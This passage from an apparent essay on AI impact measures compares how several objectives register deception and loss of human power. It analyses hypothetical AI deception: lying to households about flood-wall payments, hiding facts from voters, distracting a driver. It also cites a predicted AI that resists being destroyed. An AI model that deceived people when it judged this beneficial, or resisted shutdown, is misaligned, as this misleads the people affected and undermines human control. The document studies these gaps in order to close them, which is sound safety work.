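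The objective handles part of the town example correctly. It gives the assistant no incentive to mislead people for gain, and it doesn't penalize the assistant for correcting the false belief in G. But if the assistant's *task* were to correct that belief, and beliefs were marked as delicate, it would earn the same reward whatever it told people, so designers would have to exempt the beliefs it is supposed to change. They also need a causal diagram of the people involved, some way to observe their states of mind, and a simulation or extra assumptions to calculate effects that experiments can't isolate. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice of what to mark as delicate as a complicated ethical decision.

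*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later made the connection with intention more precise. It defines what it means for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally and proves that this requires a causal path from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to the agent's reward. Cutting every such path therefore rules out intentional harm in this sense, but not recklessness.

### What people can expect when the agent has finished

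A measure can also register accidental harm if it follows the consequences for people's lives. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, studied an agent that does its work and then leaves the world to others, like a student using a shared kitchen. When it finishes, it receives its ordinary reward plus a multiple of

F = Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀))

Each V is one guess about what other people want and how they will behave, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. V(s′) is the total reward those people can expect from the state the agent leaves the world in, and V(s₀) is what they could have expected from the starting state. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two, the agent loses reward for making people's prospects worse but earns nothing for improving them. The researchers also tried versions that reward improvements.

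Giving even slight weight to others' rewards can greatly reduce the harm an agent does to them. In one test in the 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate*, two agents needed the only key to a workshop. An agent that ignored the other left with the key and scored −24, while the other couldn't finish and scored −123. Once the agent gave the other's reward a weight above 1/90, it returned the key, which lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90.

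In those experiments everyone could see the whole kitchen or workshop, so nobody could be mistaken about it. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extended the measure to beliefs by replacing V(s) with V(h, s), where h is everything the person has observed and s is the actual state. People act on what they have observed, but what happens to them depends on the actual state, so a false belief lowers V if it leads them to act badly.

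In one of their tests, a robot cooks a meal, and a person who couldn't see it working then uses the kitchen. A robot that gives no weight to the person's interests puts all the utensils and dishes in the nearest cupboard. A robot that gives them weight but assumes the person can see everything puts the items where they would be quickest to reach. A robot that also takes the person's beliefs into account puts each item back where the person expects to find it, which lowers its own score by 4 points. In another test, only this last robot walks around a "wet floor" sign instead of knocking it over, which prevents the person from slipping.

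This measure comes closer than any other so far to distinguishing misleading people from informing them, and it does so without checking whether a statement is true. In the earlier example of the town's budget votes, residents lost 80 of the 100 points they could have had over ten years because of the belief in F. V falls by those 80 points, a loss that attainable utility did not register. Correcting the belief in G doesn't lower V if it helps people choose well, so the assistant isn't penalized for it.

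The drawback is that the designer has to supply information about people that the other measures were meant to do without. The agent must be told that one budget is worth 10 points a year to the residents and the other only 2, or at least be given a range of guesses. If it assigns an even chance to F affecting nothing they care about, the expected loss is 40 instead of 80. Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to obtain realistic guesses, and in the kitchen experiments Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible ways of behaving by hand.

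Adding up prospects also allows trades that people might reject. An agent could mislead the town, lowering the total by 80 points, and cancel the penalty by making free deliveries that raise it by 80. The 2021 preprint acknowledges that an agent might do just enough good to balance its harm, and that different people's rewards may be on scales that nobody knows how to compare.

Deception incurs no penalty if it improves outcomes or leaves them unchanged. In the last kitchen experiment, an open cupboard reveals expired food, and a person who sees it will eat it and fall ill. The considerate robot closes the cupboard. Closing it seems harmless, but by the same reasoning an assistant could hide accurate information from voters because it predicts they would misuse it. Klassen and colleagues point out that their method can't penalize false beliefs directly, and they call for measures that represent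 beliefs explicitly.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power doesn't require the agent to know what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, consider all the goals a person might have, and treat each goal as a set of states of the world. For every goal, the AI estimates C, the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, counting later success slightly less. Their individual power is

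I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. The unit is the bit, so someone who can be certain of achieving any one of k goals has log₂ k bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, their 2026 revision, derives the formula from a list of properties that a measure of power should have.

C is squared so that reliable options count for more. Someone with two certain options has 1 bit of power. Someone with four options that each succeed half the time has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, although the chances add up to 2 in both cases. The 2026 paper allows any exponent above 1 and uses 2 partly for symmetry. With k goals, power then ranges from −log₂ k, when the outcome is left entirely to chance, to log₂ k, when the person has full control.

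Suppose a resident has four possible goals and, ignoring delays, is certain to achieve whichever one she chooses. A false belief then halves her chance of achieving two of them.

| Situation | Chances for the four goals | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |
| Holds the false belief | 1, 1, ½, ½ | 1.32 bits |
| Holds it, but the AI's model leaves it out | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |
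| Someone has changed which goals she wants | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |

The measure registers the deception only if the AI's model of her behaviour includes the false belief. If the model assumes that she always finds the best route to a goal, her power stays at 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham do allow for mistakes. With an exponent of 2, their AI would offer a person about (e^β − 1) options, where β describes how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 2 it would offer about six, because with more options the person would make so many mistakes that their power would fall. The same framework could represent a belief in F, but somebody would have to build it into the model.

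The last row of the table shows a different kind of gap. The formula counts every possible goal equally, whatever she currently wants, so an assistant could persuade her to want something else without lowering her power. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way deliberately, arguing that goals change and that nobody can infer them reliably from behaviour. But their measure therefore misses the shifts in what people want that Carroll and colleagues set out to penalize.

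Like averaging over goals, counting them all equally dilutes the loss of important ones. If a deception puts five of 100 goals out of reach, power falls only from 6.64 bits to 6.57. The designer can change this figure by defining goals more broadly or narrowly, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that this leaves room for distortion and manipulation. It suggests that an AI could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, which would bring information about what people want back into the measure.

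To combine individuals, Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to people with little power, using

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how much weight the weakest receive. At ξ = 1, the value in the 2025 paper, raising one person's power from 1 bit to any height can't make up for taking another person's last bit. In the town, if all 10,000 residents start with 2 bits and a deception reduces 5,000 of them to 1.32, P falls by 0.38 bits. Leaving 1,000 residents with no choices at all would lower it by the same amount. The measure can therefore rate a quiet harm to many people as seriously as a drastic harm to fewer.

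### A measure of power that can reward deception

Heitzig and Potham want the AI to increase human power, not just avoid reducing it. Usually the AI is meant to maximise power softly, favouring actions that increase it without pursuing the highest figure above all else. The 2026 paper also mentions using the measure as a limit, for example by forbidding the AI to let long-term human power fall. That use would be closer to an impact measure.

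In all five training runs in a small simulated world, a robot that followed the 2025 version fetched a key, unlocked a door that a human couldn't open, and moved out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go. The result is encouraging for this kind of help, but it doesn't show whether the robot would exploit false beliefs, because the human had none.

Both papers warn that the AI might deceive people about one another when accurate beliefs would make people's goals harder to achieve. This can happen when people who understand each other's behaviour end up with a result that is bad for everyone. Suppose a flood wall needs contributions from 60 of 100 households, and each household would rather let the others pay. If the AI tells every household that exactly 59 others have paid, each believes that its own contribution will decide whether the wall is built. The lie leads all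 100 to pay, so the wall protects them and their power rises.

Heitzig and Potham list "potential strategic manipulation of human beliefs" among the behaviours that might emerge. They consider it unclear whether this would be undesirable, since it would occur only when it increased total human power. To address it, they suggest penalizing the gap between what people expect others to do and what the AI's model predicts. The penalty would discourage the lie about the wall, because the households expect 59 contributions but there are 100. It wouldn't cover F, which concerns the town's finances, not anyone's behaviour.

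Their uncertainty is reasonable for a single wall. It seems less reasonable for a system that lies whenever lying helps, because people who discover this lose a source they relied on. The measure could include that loss only if the AI predicted that they would find out.

The measure also counts power that people have only because the AI helps them. A town that could do nothing without its assistant would score well as long as the assistant worked. The 2026 paper therefore predicts that the AI would usually let people pause it but would try to prevent them from destroying it, since they would then lose its help for good. Heitzig and Potham propose making the AI assume that it may stop working, or start working against people, at any moment. An AI that planned for its own failure would have more reason to keep people able to manage without it.

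### What people can attain and what they think they can attain

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised a difficulty for every measure of what people can attain. People's goals concern things in their own picture of the world, and these things may not exist. Someone who believes in ghosts may care whether the ghosts are happy. An agent meant to preserve this person's ability to make ghosts happy has to decide what that means.

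An impact measure could preserve what a person *thinks* is attainable, but this rewards deceit. Suppose a town believes that its savings would pay for ten schools, when they would really pay for four. An agent that tells the residents the truth lowers their estimate and incurs a penalty, which it could avoid by saying nothing. It could even waste the savings without a penalty, as long as nobody found out. Turner accepted the point and added another example, in which a person is about to realize that they are driving towards a cliff. The realization would lower their estimate of what they can attain, so the agent has a reason to distract them.

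Alternatively, the agent could preserve what the person can actually attain. It would then no longer be rewarded for deceiving people about the schools, because the savings would pay for four schools whatever anyone believed. But somebody would have to decide what people's concepts refer to, and that question has no answer in the case of the ghosts.

The measures that include people's prospects or power take this second approach. Klassen and colleagues calculate reward from the actual state of the kitchen, and Heitzig and Potham define goals as sets of states in the AI's own model. This works well for goals such as crossing a bridge, which the AI and the residents understand in the same way. It is much less reliable for goals such as a fair election or a trustworthy newspaper. An AI might represent a fair election as one in which officials count every valid vote correctly. Elections could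 then stop being fair in the residents' sense, for instance because most residents copy one adviser, while still being fair according to the AI's model.

A designer could give the AI several interpretations of each concept and penalize a loss under any of them. That would protect people better against a bad translation, but it would also block more of the useful changes, and somebody would still have to choose the interpretations. The dilemma is therefore worst for the social concepts that matter most in quiet catastrophes.

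### Things that lie between people

Changes in trust and institutions are hard for these measures to register because trust and institutions don't belong to any one person. Every depositor in a bank may begin to expect the others to rush to withdraw their money, even if no depositor's preferences or opinion of the bank's loans have changed. A penalty on shifts in each person's preferences would not register this change in expectations.

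Heitzig and Potham's measure can register some of this loss because its model of a person can include what that person expects others to do. Suppose each of the 100 depositors in the earlier example has four possible goals and needs her deposit back in full to achieve any of them. In the calm outcome she is certain to get it, so she has 2 bits of power. In a run the bank can pay only 78 people in full, so if her place in the queue is random, she has log₂(4 × 0.78²), or about 1.28 bits. An AI that understood the depositors' expectations would register this loss before anyone withdrew money, but a measure based on the bank's assets could not.

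A path-specific objective is simpler, because designers can mark public facts, as well as private beliefs, as delicate. One example from Farquhar and colleagues is the market price of an asset, which it may be illegal to influence deliberately. A designer could add the result of an election or the number of withdrawals people expect. The agent would then have no reason to start a bank run for gain. But trust in a bank isn't stable in the sense their method requires, because a careless remark can start a run even if no one intends it.

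Voting is even harder to capture with a measure that adds up individuals' power. Suppose 10,001 residents choose between budgets A and B by majority vote, and these are the only two goals. The AI knows nothing about their preferences, so it assumes each of the other residents is equally likely to vote for A or B. One resident's vote then breaks a tie about 0.8% of the time, which raises her chance of getting the budget she wants from 50% to 50.4%. Her power is log₂(2 × 0.504²), or −0.98 bits. If the town replaces the vote with a coin toss, her power falls to −1 bit. She loses only 0.02 bits because she had almost no individual control over the result.

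The town as a whole has lost much more. If all the residents wanted the same budget, voting would guarantee it, so together they had 1 bit of power, and with the coin they have −1. In a footnote, the 2026 paper suggests measuring groups' power over shared goals this way. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to directly measuring what an institution gives people.

A designer measuring group power would have to choose which groups to count, such as households, neighbourhoods, unions, parties or the town as a whole, because the town's residents could form more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ groups, far too many for any computer to assess. A rule that lets a regional minority block decisions might give that minority more power as a group and the majority less. Constitutions settle such questions after long political argument, and a designer who selected the groups would be settling them in advance.
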